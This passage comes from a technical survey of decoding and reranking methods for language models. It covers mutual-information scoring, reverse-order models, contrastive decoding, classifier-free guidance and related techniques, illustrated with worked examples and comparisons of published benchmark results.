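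The tuned weights are consistent with this. λ₁ and λ₂ were 0.8 and 1 on MultiWOZ, 1.2 and 1.2 on CamRest676, and 0.4 and 1 on SMCalFlow. By the algebra above, the net weights on log p(y) were 0.2, 0 and 0.6, so if the models were consistent with Bayes' rule, none of these settings would penalise a generic reply. Liu and colleagues also pretrained all three networks on the same data, so the gain can't come from the prior having seen more text. The remaining explanations are the length reward and the combination of networks that make different mistakes. A fair test of the second would be to average several direct models, which gave Yee and colleagues about a quarter of their total improvement, but Liu and colleagues didn't include this comparison.

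### Probable translations and probable replies

BLEU scores are good evidence of some faults in translations, because a translation that stops early, drops a phrase or is about something else scores badly. The BLEU gains that Yee and colleagues report therefore show that the combined score finds better translations among the candidates. Small differences in BLEU are weaker evidence. In the system of Tran and colleagues, for example, correcting punctuation to suit each language added 1.7 points when translating from English, more than eight times what reranking added.

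BLEU scores on translations can't show whether a method makes output less generic, because translations have little room to be generic. No English sentence could pass as a translation of almost any German one, the way "I don't know" can pass as a reply to almost any question. BLEU can even favour bland wording, as in the earlier example of the four-word sentences.

The prior p(y) also has a different role in translation than in dialogue. A source sentence fixes most of the content of its translation. Among candidates that express that content, the one with the higher p(y) is usually more natural English, so it makes sense to reward it. A chat message leaves the content of the reply open, and a reply with a high p(y) is often a generic one that people give to many different messages.

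The invented counts from the previous section show the effect. For "What is your name?", "I don't know." had a probability of 0.10 given the question and 0.05 overall, and "My name is Robert." had 0.02 and 0.0004. The reverse probabilities were 0.02 and 0.50. With λ₁ fixed at 1, the combined scores are:

| λ₂ | "I don't know." | "My name is Robert." |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.21 | −4.61 |
| 0.5 | −7.71 | −8.52 |
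| 1 | −9.21 | −12.43 |

Without the prior, "My name is Robert." scores highest. Once λ₂ passes one third, "I don't know." scores highest again, even though the reverse model gives the other reply a much higher score. At λ₂ = 1, the gap between the two replies is exactly twice the gap under the direct model, as the algebra implies. A chatbot that copied the equal weights of the translation systems would be no better at avoiding generic replies unless its direct model had misestimated their probabilities.

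Tuned weights don't always follow this contrast. In one of Müller and colleagues' German-to-English systems, the best weights were 0.7 for the direct model, 0.26 for the reverse model and 0.04 for the prior. Dividing by 0.7 gives a λ₁ of 0.37 and a λ₂ of 0.06, so this translation system used a mild form of MMI. The best weight for a weak prior may be small whatever the task.

A booking assistant falls between translation and open-ended chat. The request and the database largely determine what a good reply has to contain, as a source sentence does for its translation, and leave mostly the wording open. That would explain why the prior could be the most useful part of Liu and colleagues' score. It would also explain why their result is weak evidence about a chatbot that has to answer "How was your weekend?"

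## Scoring the prompt from the reply with large language models

The chatbots and translation systems of 2015 to 2021 got p(x|y) from a separately trained reverse model. Large language models offer two other ways, and Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues tested both in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024).

One way to score a prompt from its reply is to give an ordinary language model the reply first. To score "My name is Robert." as a reply to "What is your name?", a program writes the reply, then "is the answer to", then the question. It then adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the tokens after the reply. This needs no extra training, but the order is unusual, since most writing puts the question before the answer.

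The other way is to train a model from scratch on text in reverse token order, so that it learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one. The chain rule works from either end of a text, so for a message of S tokens

p(x|y) = p(x_S|y) × p(x_{S−1}|x_S, y) × … × p(x₁|x₂, …, x_S, y).

The program feeds in the reply backwards, then scores the question from its last token to its first. A model that processes text in this order normally gets an answer before its question.

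In both cases, the program scores the same question for every candidate, so the number of factors doesn't depend on the reply's length and a long reply isn't penalised for having more tokens. Yerram and colleagues also found this useful for searching medical documents. They measured rankings with NDCG, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. Ranking documents by the probability of the query given the document scored 48.1 out of 100 with a prompted model. Ranking them by the probability of the document given the query scored 3.9. A long technical document is improbable after any short query, and differences in the documents' own wording can easily outweigh the effect of the query.

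### Choosing among 16 replies

Yerram and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.0 write 16 replies, at a temperature of 0.8, to each of the 805 questions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of writing, chat, reasoning and general-knowledge requests. Each scoring method then chose one reply per question, and a version of GPT-4 judged that reply against one it had written. The adjusted win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer replies. The reverse scorers were versions of Google's PaLM 2 and ranked the replies by the reverse score alone.

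| How the reply was chosen | Adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply, no ranking | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemini's own likelihood | 27.1% | 17.7% |
| Likelihood under another forward model | 24.3% | 17.1% |
| Reverse score, prompted forward model | 29.2% | 22.7% |
| Reverse score, model trained in both orders | 31.2% | 22.7% |
| Reverse score, model trained in reverse order | 32.4% | 24.4% |

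The paper's headline gain of "up to 5%" is the 5.4-point difference between the table's last row and Gemini's own likelihood. Scoring the question from the reply instead of the reply from the question, with the same kind of model, added 4.9 points. Training in reverse order added about 3 more.

The gains were much smaller when the candidates came from Mixtral, a family of open models. For the larger Mixtral model, the reverse-trained scorer reached a win rate of 31.8 per cent, against 30.7 for the model's own likelihood. For a smaller Mixtral model, compared with the larger one, the win rates were 44.1 and 43.6 per cent. The standard errors were 1.2 to 1.5 points, so these gains could be due to chance. Reverse-order training was also less clearly useful. The prompted forward model did about as well as the reverse-trained one on the larger Mixtral's replies, though it did worse than the generator's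 own likelihood on the smaller one's.

Without the length adjustment, the reverse-trained scorer led by 2.7 and 5.1 points on the two Mixtral tests. The adjustment probably removed most of this lead because ranking by likelihood had picked shorter replies, as direct decoding tends to do. If so, much of the lead came from choosing longer replies.

### Why ranking by likelihood acts like a lower temperature

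Yerram and colleagues also compared the two rankings mathematically. A standard way to set up preference training is to raise a model's average reward without moving its probabilities too far from the original ones. The solution gives each reply a new probability proportional to p(y|x) × e^(α × reward), where α is larger if the developer allows a bigger change. Choosing the highest-reward reply from N samples approximates this solution.

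If the reward is the model's own log-likelihood, the new probability is proportional to

p(y|x)^(1+α).

This widens the gap between probable and improbable replies without changing their order, just as a temperature below 1 does for tokens. If the reward is instead the reverse score, log p(x|y), the new probability is proportional to

p(y|x) × p(x|y)^α,

and the order can change.

In the earlier example with invented counts for "What is your name?", "I don't know." had a probability of 0.10 and "My name is Robert." had 0.02, a ratio of 5 to 1. With α = 1, the likelihood reward raises this ratio to 25 to 1. The reverse probabilities were 0.02 and 0.50, so the reverse reward instead makes "My name is Robert." five times as probable as "I don't know."

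This sharpening applies to complete replies, whereas temperature applies to single tokens, so the comparison is inexact. In the small "yes" and "ok" tree, a temperature of 0.5 on each token gave "ok ok" 35 times in 100 and the empty reply about 2 times. Squaring the probabilities of the complete replies gives "ok ok" 43 times and the empty reply about 6 times. Greater sharpening concentrates the samples on the most probable complete reply, which can differ from the reply greedy decoding would choose.

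Ranking by likelihood therefore selects generic replies more often as the candidate list grows. In the earlier example, 1,000 good replies share 99 per cent of the probability and "I don't know" has 1 per cent. If the system draws 16 samples and keeps the most probable, it returns "I don't know" whenever the list contains it, which happens 15 per cent of the time. With 100 samples, this rises to 63 per cent.

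Yerram and colleagues add a toy model of factual errors. In it, a forward model sometimes confuses questions that differ by one token, answering "What is the capital of Australia?" as if it were about Austria. The reverse model likewise confuses answers that differ by one token. If the right answers to similar questions always differ by more than one token, the two models never make the same mistake, and combining them leaves only right answers. The proof doesn't cover one-word answers such as "Vienna" and "Canberra", which can differ by a single token. Yerram and colleagues accept that the assumptions are stylised, and they tested mainly short questions with long answers.

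### LEDOM and mathematics

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained openly available reverse-order models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens, of which 284 billion were general text, 103 billion mathematics and 48 billion code. Given a calculation that three eggs a day for seven days makes 21, LEDOM wrote a question about a cat that eats three eggs a day.

LEDOM is a poor problem solver. The 7-billion version answered 1.7 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K correctly, while a forward model of the same size, trained on the same data, answered 16.8 per cent. But a model can be useful for scoring without being good at generating, as Bhosale and colleagues found with small reverse models for translation. Yin and colleagues trained LEDOM further on 100,000 mathematics examples and used it to choose among solutions written by three specialised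 forward models. Their score is

p(y|x)^(1−λ) × p(x|y)^λ,

where x is the problem and y a solution. Its logarithm is exactly the reverse form of the 2015 MMI score.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Random" means picking one of the sampled solutions at random.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | Greedy | 42.0 | 81.8 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
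| | Random | 40.7 | 81.1 | 8.97 | 18.6 |
| | Reverse reranking | 43.6 | 84.1 | 13.3 | 27.5 |
| QwenMath | Greedy | 78.0 | 95.6 | 16.7 | 55.0 |
| | Random | 73.9 | 94.7 | 11.3 | 48.3 |
| | Reverse reranking | 80.8 | 96.1 | 23.3 | 57.5 |
| OpenMath2 | Greedy | 64.0 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| | Random | 56.2 | 87.1 | 10.0 | 24.8 |
| | Reverse reranking | 65.0 | 91.0 | 16.7 | 40.0 |
| | Step-level search | 65.4 | 91.8 | 6.7 | 42.5 |

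The last two columns come from American school competitions, and the gains there look large because the tests are small. Apart from the random baseline, every score is a multiple of one thirtieth on AIME and one fortieth on AMC, which implies 30 and 40 problems. Compared with greedy choice, reranking raised the number of AIME problems solved from 3 to 4 for DeepSeekMath, from 5 to 7 for QwenMath and from 3 to 5 for OpenMath2. On AMC, the same models went from 5 to 11, from 22 to 23 and from 16 to 16, so six of the seven extra problems came from DeepSeekMath. On the larger MATH-500, the gains were 8, 14 and 5 problems out of 500.

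Reranking never did worse than greedy choice in these 12 comparisons, so its advantage is probably real, but it is small. The gains over random choice are larger and show that the score carries some information about which solutions are right. For OpenMath2 on MATH-500, random choice was 7.8 points worse than greedy, while reranking was 1 point better.

These baselines don't isolate LEDOM's contribution. The combined score includes the forward model's likelihood, so the natural comparison would have been a ranking by that likelihood alone (λ = 0). Yin and colleagues also don't compare LEDOM with a majority vote among the final answers or with a trained verifier, a model that has learned to recognise correct solutions. The candidate lists were short, with four solutions per problem.

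In the step-level search, the forward model wrote a solution one step at a time. It proposed three next steps for each of four partial solutions, and the search kept the four with the best combined scores. Yin and colleagues tried this only with OpenMath2. It gave the best results on three of the four tests, but on AIME it solved 2 problems, fewer than greedy choice (3) and reranking (5). The shortfall on AIME could be chance, since the numbers are so small. It may also be that a reverse model needs context and is less useful for unfinished output, as Yee and colleagues found in translation. In a separate test of the step-level search on MATH-500 and GSM8K, accuracy rose as Yin and colleagues increased the number of samples from 1 to 64.

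### Which mistakes a reverse score can detect

In one GSM8K problem where LEDOM's reverse score helped, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40 per cent, the computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download again from the beginning. QwenMath's most probable solution ignored the need to start again and gave 140 minutes. The reverse score favoured a solution that included downloading the whole file again and gave the right answer, 160. The words "from the beginning" in the problem are easier to predict from a solution that accounts for them, so the reverse model is good at detecting omissions, as it is in translation.

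Reverse scoring is much less useful for mistakes in calculation. If one solution contains "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and another "16 − 3 − 4 = 8", the problem is about equally easy to guess from either, so their reverse scores are nearly the same.

The other form of the score, which subtracts λ log p(y), gives the same result. A model that is good at arithmetic might give "9" a probability of 0.95 after "16 − 3 − 4 =" and "8" a probability of 0.01, whether or not the prompt includes the problem. The right solution then leads by log 95, or 4.55, under both the direct model and the prior, so subtracting the prior with λ = 0.5 halves the lead, and λ = 1 removes it. The penalty discounts whatever makes a solution probable in general, including correct arithmetic.

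The penalty also favours longer solutions, because they tend to have a lower p(y) and subtracting λ log p(y) raises their score more. Suppose a correct solution has 300 tokens and a wrong one has 100, and both average a log-probability per token of −0.2 given the problem and −0.3 without it. The direct model scores the short solution −20 and the long one −60. With λ = 0.5, the scores are −5 and −15, so the gap narrows, and once λ passes two thirds the long solution scores higher. The same would happen if the long solution were the wrong one. The advantage from length is limited, though, because p(x|y) can't exceed 1. Once a solution has made the problem almost certain, further tokens only lower the score.

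### Comparison with trained reward models and verifiers

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version of reverse scoring called FLIP. A language model reads only the reply and writes the instruction that most plausibly produced it. The score is the word overlap between this guess and the real instruction, so the method doesn't need token probabilities.

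In RewardBench 2, a scorer has to pick the best of four replies, so random guessing gets 25 per cent. FLIP averaged 34.5 per cent across 13 small models. The same models got at most 21.0 per cent when asked to judge the replies directly, partly because answers that the test program couldn't parse counted as wrong. On parseable answers alone, FLIP scored 40.2 per cent and direct judging 34.3 per cent.

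Reward models trained on human and model preferences did much better than FLIP. The table compares FLIP running on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward model built from the same model and trained on 26 million preference pairs.

| Test | FLIP | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 65.7% | 79.5% |
| Factual accuracy | 28.4% | 58.0% |
| Following precise instructions | 24.6% | 40.0% |
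| Mathematics | 26.3% | 71.6% |

The trained model's figures come from a leaderboard with slightly more lenient scoring, but that can't explain gaps this large. FLIP was far above chance only at detecting off-topic replies, which is what a reverse score should be good at. Its result on mathematics was close to chance, and LEDOM's better results on the subject may come from its extra mathematical training, its use of token probabilities or the forward likelihood in its score.

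Training on a reverse score taught DialoGPT to copy the prompt, but copying became less common when Wang and colleagues used FLIP as a training reward. The share of replies that copied the whole prompt fell from 5.3 to 2.3 per cent, and the share that copied part of it fell from 29.3 to 20.3 per cent.

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, got a stronger result by reversing a different part of the process. His inverse model estimates the probability of a solution's reasoning given the problem and the final answer. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers to reach a target, choosing the candidate with the highest score was right 96.9 per cent of the time, against 75.3 per cent for majority voting.

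This is better evidence for trained verifiers than for reverse scoring. When Korman trained the inverse model only on correct solutions, it tended to ignore the answer, a form of explaining away. He therefore also trained it to give correct solutions a higher probability than incorrect ones, which requires knowing which solutions are correct. Countdown makes this easy, because a short program can check whether an expression reaches the target.

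Majority voting is a more demanding baseline than random choice. Many solutions can reach the same answer, and a vote adds up their probabilities, so it avoids the splitting of probability that makes the mode unreliable. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) uses majority voting as the baseline, and every method it compares chooses from the same four solutions. It also reports how often at least one of the four is right, which is the upper limit for any method of choosing. A similar comparison would show whether LEDOM improves on a simple vote. Voting doesn't carry over to open conversation, where two good replies rarely reach the same "answer".

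### Mathematics scores and generic replies

Better mathematics accuracy from reverse scoring is weak evidence about whether it reduces generic replies. A solution has to use the numbers in its problem, so no stock solution fits most problems the way "I don't know" fits most questions. When a reverse score improves accuracy, it does so by ranking specific attempts, some of which get part of the problem wrong or leave it out.

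The AlpacaEval results are more relevant because the benchmark's requests are open-ended. But a win rate doesn't show why the judge preferred a reply, and the reverse score could have won by choosing replies that covered more of the request. Bukhari and colleagues' test on customer-service conversations is more direct, since the correction moved true replies above generic ones.

Reverse scoring can also wrongly reject a generic reply. "I can't help with that" fits many requests, so it is hard to guess the request from it, even when refusing is the right response. Wang and colleagues left the safety part of RewardBench 2 out of their tests for this reason. They also left out a part in which every reply was a single word, so their results don't cover cases where the best reply is very short or generic.

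## Subtracting the context-free prediction at each token

A reverse score needs a finished reply, but the other form of mutual information, log p(y|x) − λ log p(y), can guide a reply from its first token. Li, Galley and colleagues needed a separate language model for the second term, and they subtracted that term for only the first few tokens. A single large language model can supply both terms. A program runs the model with and without the message, subtracts λ times the second set of scores from the first, and samples the next token from the result.

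### One step with five words

Write h for the reply so far, p(w|x, h) for the probability of w as the next token, and q(w) for a context-free prediction of that token. The adjusted score is

score(w) = log p(w|x, h) + α [log p(w|x, h) − log q(w)],

where α sets the strength. If q(w) is p(w|h), the part in brackets is the pointwise mutual information between the message and the next token, given the reply so far. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Programs can use raw logits instead of log-probabilities, because the two differ by a constant that is the same for every token, and the softmax cancels it.

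Suppose the message is "Where are the keys?", the reply so far is "In the", and the vocabulary has five words.

| Next word | With the message | Without it | Adjusted, α = 0.5 | Adjusted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | 40% | 40% | 28% | 12% |
| drawer | 30% | 5% | 51% | 53% |
| morning | 20% | 45% | 9% | 3% |
| end | 9% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| keyboard | 1% | 0.01% | 7% | 30% |

The question makes "drawer" six times as likely, so it now ranks above "house", which is equally likely with or without the question. With α = 0.5, "drawer" scores 1.5 × log 0.30 − 0.5 × log 0.05 = −0.31, and "house" scores −0.92. But the question also makes "keyboard", a poor answer, 100 times as likely, probably because of the word "keys". At α = 1, its probability rises from 1 per cent to 30 per cent. Ranking by log p − log q alone would put it first.

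Rearranging the formula reveals a second effect:

score(w) = (1 + α) [log p(w|x, h) − (α/(1 + α)) log q(w)].

The brackets contain the MMI score with λ = α/(1 + α), and multiplying it by 1 + α is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + α). At α = 0.5, the prior has a weight of one third and the temperature is 0.67. That temperature alone would raise "house" to 47 per cent and leave "drawer" at 31, so the change in order must come from the subtraction. A fair test of these methods would compare them with plain sampling at the matching temperature.

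### What each method subtracts

In their survey of decoding methods, Wang and colleagues group many techniques under this formula. The techniques differ mainly in their choice of q(w). In the table, p is the full prediction and q is the subtracted one.

| Method | What q(w) is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional PMI decoding | a separate language model's prediction from the reply so far | log p − λ log q if the model is uncertain, otherwise log p |
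| Contrastive decoding | a smaller model's prediction | log p − log q, for plausible tokens only |
| Classifier-free guidance | the same model's prediction without the prompt | (1 + α) log p − α log q |
| Context-aware decoding | the same model's prediction without a supplied document | (1 + α) log p − α log q |
| Variance-Calibrated Modulation | one fixed prediction, reused at every step | (1 + α) log p − α log q − repetition penalty |
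| Temporal Guidance | the model's forecast from one token earlier | (1 + α) log p − α log q, for plausible tokens only |

### A prior that follows the reply

Conditional PMI decoding is closest to the original MMI score, because its token priors add up to log p(y) for the whole reply. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) used it to generate one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They suspected that an uncertain model falls back on common phrases that the article doesn't support.

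Their test used 500 summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. With BART, a pretrained summariser, the entropy of the next-token prediction averaged 3.12 where an unsupported passage began and 2.39 at supported words. They therefore subtracted the prior only when the entropy exceeded a threshold. This lowered ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, by 1.0 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent when they subtracted the prior at every step.

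The evidence that the summaries became more accurate is weak. One automatic measure of factual support rose from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART and from 0.155 to 0.167 for a weaker summariser. A second measure fell for both summarisers. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the first measure more because it uses a model trained on the same kind of summary.

### A smaller model

Contrastive decoding subtracts a small model's predictions from those of a larger model in the same family. Small models are more prone to repetition and dull continuations, so the subtraction should remove the milder forms of these faults from the large model's output. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) paired the 13-billion-parameter version of a model called OPT with the 125-million-parameter version.

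Repetitive text had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token under the large model, while human text had −3.20, so ranking by probability alone would favour the repetitive text. The contrastive score was higher for human text, at 0.62 against 0.21 for repetitive text.

Scoring tokens only by the difference log p − log q can favour tokens that are very unlikely under both models. The nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one, and this ratio of about 37,500 was the highest of any token. The difference can also rank a correct token too low when both models give it a high probability. Both gave the second half of the word "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99 after the first half, so the difference was close to zero and worse continuations scored higher.

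Li, Holtzman and colleagues solved both problems with a plausibility floor, which limits the search to tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth of the top token's. In the five-word example, the floor is 4 per cent, which removes "keyboard". After the first half of "unicorn", only the correct ending remains.

Contrastive decoding needs the floor. Its score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of machine text resembles human text, was 0.92 out of 1 with the floor and 0.01 without it. With the floor, judges preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as top-p sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency.

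The smaller model also saw only the last token of the prompt, which brings the method close to mutual information. If the two models were the same, the score would be exactly the 2015 MMI objective. Judges preferred the method's output for coherence in 42 per cent of comparisons, and output from a version in which the small model saw the whole prompt in 40 per cent. The restriction therefore made little difference, and most of the gain came from the difference in model size.

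### The same model without its prompt or document

Classifier-free guidance comes from image generators, where it makes a picture follow its caption more closely. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to text by running the model with and without the prompt. The paper's strength setting γ equals 1 + α. For the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", the subtraction raised the scores of words about dragons and Paris and lowered the scores of words such as "Queensland" and "1913".

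With α = 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model predicted the last word of a passage correctly 81.3 per cent of the time, up from 73.6 per cent without guidance. Guidance takes two passes through the network for each token, so Sanchez and colleagues also compared it with a model twice the size. They found no significant difference on five of nine tasks, while guidance did better on two and the larger model did better on the other two.

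The subtracted prediction can also use a different prompt instead of none. In a test with a chatbot, Sanchez and colleagues changed the system prompt, for example to ask for a sad response, and subtracted the prediction made under the default system prompt. At α = 2, judges said the guided reply followed the new system prompt better 75 per cent of the time, and the reply remained as relevant to the user's question.

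Guidance reduces variety, as expected from its hidden temperature. The average entropy of the next-token prediction fell from 5.4 to 4.7. With a small code-writing model, α = 0.1 raised the share of programming tasks solved in one attempt from 11.0 to 11.8 per cent, but lowered the share solved at least once in 100 attempts from 22.0 to 20.1 per cent.

Context-aware decoding keeps the question in both passes and removes only the supplied document from one of them. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) aims to make models rely on the document when it contradicts their training. In one example, LLaMA receives a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers "Two" when asked how many there were. If the model also favours "Two" without the document, the subtraction lowers that answer's score.

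They tested this on questions whose documents they had altered to give a different answer. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the document's answer 9.6 per cent of the time with ordinary greedy choice and 37.7 per cent with α = 1. Temperature does not affect greedy choice, so this gain must come from the subtraction. ROUGE-L for news summaries rose from 25.8 to 31.8, but some of that gain may come from less random sampling, because both systems sampled their output and α = 0.5 also lowered the temperature to 0.67.

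### One fixed vector

To avoid the second pass, Ding and colleagues compute one set of logits from an empty text and subtract it at every step. Their method, Variance-Calibrated Modulation (VCM), also penalises repeated tokens:

new logit = z(w) + α [z(w) − z₀(w) − c(w) × σ].

Here z(w) is the token's ordinary logit, z₀(w) is its logit after the empty text, c(w) is the number of times the token occurred in the last 128 tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of all the logits at that step. The logits are more spread out when the model is confident, so the penalty grows with the model's confidence.

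VCM added 1 to 2 per cent to generation time, while contrastive decoding added 43 to 62 per cent. The hidden temperature is 0.625 at the α of 0.6 that Ding and colleagues used for continuing encyclopedia text. At their settings for trivia questions and school mathematics, it is 0.67 and 0.91 respectively.

They added VCM to nine sampling methods. The table shows its results with top-p sampling and the results for each half of the method. They used Qwen3-8B for 1,314 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model for 1,500 TriviaQA questions and the 1,319 GSM8K problems. MAUVE scores are out of 100.

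| Method | WikiText (MAUVE) | TriviaQA (correct) | GSM8K (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p alone | 2.8 | 49.8% | 73.9% |
| + contrastive decoding | 3.4 | 49.9% | 75.9% |
| + PMI term only | 1.8 | 44.9% | 74.7% |
| + repetition penalty only | 24.1 | 50.1% | 73.8% |
| + both (VCM) | 14.7 | 52.9% | 76.7% |

The PMI term alone made the WikiText output less like human text and lowered accuracy on trivia by almost 5 points. The repetition penalty produced the whole improvement in MAUVE, and adding the PMI term cut that improvement by almost half. The penalty and the PMI term together did best on trivia and mathematics. Those gains are about as large as the margins of error, but accuracy on both tests rose with all nine samplers.

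The large gain on WikiText also depends on the model. Qwen3-8B's ordinary output was extremely repetitive, with about 81 per cent of its word pairs occurring more than once. When Ding and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3-8B, top-p sampling already scored 84.1, and VCM raised the score to 86.6.

Ding and colleagues describe z − z₀ as an exact proxy for the mutual information between a token and its context. They are right that the unknown constants cancel, but mutual information requires each token's overall probability, averaged over all contexts, whereas z₀ gives the model's prediction for the first token of a text. Few texts begin with "of", so subtracting z₀ can promote this word although it is very common. If "of" makes up 2 per cent of running text but only 1 in 100,000 first tokens, then at α = 0.6 it gets about 96 times the weight it would get if the program used its overall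 frequency instead.

Accurate overall frequencies wouldn't solve the problem either, because each word in a stock phrase can be unremarkable on its own. Suppose the message is "Can I borrow your car?" and the reply so far is "I don't".

| Prediction | know | own |
|---|---|---|
| With the message | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Prior that follows the reply | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prior | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

At α = 0.5, subtracting the prior conditioned on the reply so far makes "own" about four times as probable as "know". The fixed prior gives both words the same probability, so subtracting it can't change their order. Instead, the hidden temperature makes "know" 1.8 times as probable as "own", up from 1.5 times.

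The experiments also give little reason to think that VCM works by estimating mutual information. Ding and colleagues tried five other fixed priors on samples of 500 items. The model's prediction after the single word "the" scored 19.8 on MAUVE and 77.4 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 17.3 and 74.2 per cent for the empty text. They keep the empty text because it is neutral. They don't report plain sampling at the matching temperature, so it is unclear how much the PMI term adds beyond sharpening. VCM sharpens the distribution considerably, cutting the average number of tokens that top-p sampling kept from 229 to 10.

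### The forecast from one token earlier

Some recent models predict the token after next as well as the next one. In *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models*, Zheng and Li (2026) use the prediction made one step earlier as q(w), since it covers the same position but lacks the most recent token. For models that predict only the next token, they trained a small add-on module and left the rest of the network unchanged.

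Their method also has a reading in terms of mutual information. Call the most recent token l and everything before it e. Given e, the mutual information between l and the next token w is

log [p(w, l|e) / (p(w|e) × p(l|e))] = log p(w|e, l) − log p(w|e).

The right-hand side is the full prediction minus the earlier forecast. The equation is exact if the forecast is the model's true probability without the last token, but a separately trained module only approximates that probability.

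Temporal Guidance raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 72.5 to 75.5 per cent on GSM8K, and from 15.2 to 27.0 per cent on a test of precise instruction-following. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 500 harder mathematics problems from 20.4 to 24.2 per cent at the best setting of α. Zheng and Li used greedy decoding throughout, so the hidden temperature can't explain these gains. On the 500 problems, the method took 15 per cent longer than greedy decoding, while contrastive decoding took at least 80 per cent longer.

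Guidance also cut the repetition rate for four-word sequences on WikiText from 35.8 to 20.4 per cent at α = 0.3. When the model continued one biography by greedy decoding, it credited an actor with the same film over and over. With guidance, it named several different films and television series, but this does not show that the actor appeared in them.

This form of mutual information rewards words that the previous token makes more probable, which can include the last word of a stock phrase. It doesn't measure whether a reply depends on the message, because both predictions include the message.

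### Synonyms that split an answer's probability

Multiple-choice tests have a related problem, because a correct option shares its probability with other wordings of the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with options that include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". A language model gives much of the probability to "Bathtub", which isn't an option, so little remains for "Whirlpool bath".

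Their correction divides each option's probability by its probability after a short neutral phrase:

score(y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y|"? the answer is:").

Suppose the question raises the probability of "Whirlpool bath" from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and that of "Puddle" from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. "Puddle" is still more probable, but the question made it only 4 times as probable, while it made "Whirlpool bath" 100 times as probable. Holtzman and colleagues measure the starting probabilities after a neutral phrase because estimates without any context "vary wildly".

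The table gives the percentage of questions that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered correctly. The second column gives the score from ignoring the question and picking the option with the highest prior. Random guessing gives about 25 per cent, or 20 per cent on CommonsenseQA.

| Test | Prior alone | Probability | Average per token | Divided by prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
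| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC, challenge | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC, easy | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The correction helped most on OpenBookQA, where the prior alone scored below chance. It hurt on easy science questions and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. There the prior alone scored well above chance, so dividing by it discarded useful evidence.

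Since the question is the same for every option, the reverse probability p(x|y) should rank the options in the same order. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) applied this form to classification under the name channel prompting. To classify the review "A three-hour yawn.", direct prompting gives the model the review and compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". Channel prompting instead gives the model "It was great." or "It was terrible." and compares the probabilities of the review, so a common label has no advantage and every word of the review affects the score. Channel prompting was more accurate, which Min and colleagues attributed to its lower variance and higher worst-case accuracy.

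Later work found that competition between wordings is only part of the problem. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023), listing the options in the prompt and adding one solved example removed the competition in most cases, but accuracy didn't always rise. For some models, both this remedy and dividing by the prior lowered accuracy.

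### Common answers that are also correct

Subtraction penalises an answer for being common, even if it is common because it is often right. Suppose a model is asked which city hosted the 1908 Olympics and gives "London", the correct answer, a probability of 0.5 and "Ghent" 0.2. Without the question, it gives "London" 0.01 and "Ghent" 0.0001, since London is the answer to many more questions. At α = 0.5, subtraction makes "Ghent" about two and a half times as probable as "London".

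Results on factual questions partly fit this pattern. With classifier-free guidance at α = 0.5, accuracy on TriviaQA fell for all four sizes of LLaMA, from 56.0 to 52.7 per cent for the smallest and from 73.3 to 71.8 for the largest. It rose slightly for the GPT-2 models, which answered at most 15 per cent correctly without guidance. Context-aware decoding did better on ordinary questions with unaltered documents, raising accuracy for six of the eight models that Shi, Han and colleagues tested. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA improved from 23.8 to 34.0 per cent. The exceptions were two versions of FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, and the larger one fell from 85.5 to 82.5 per cent. Shi, Han and colleagues attribute this loss to FLAN-T5's earlier training on the same dataset, so the subtraction probably removed useful knowledge.

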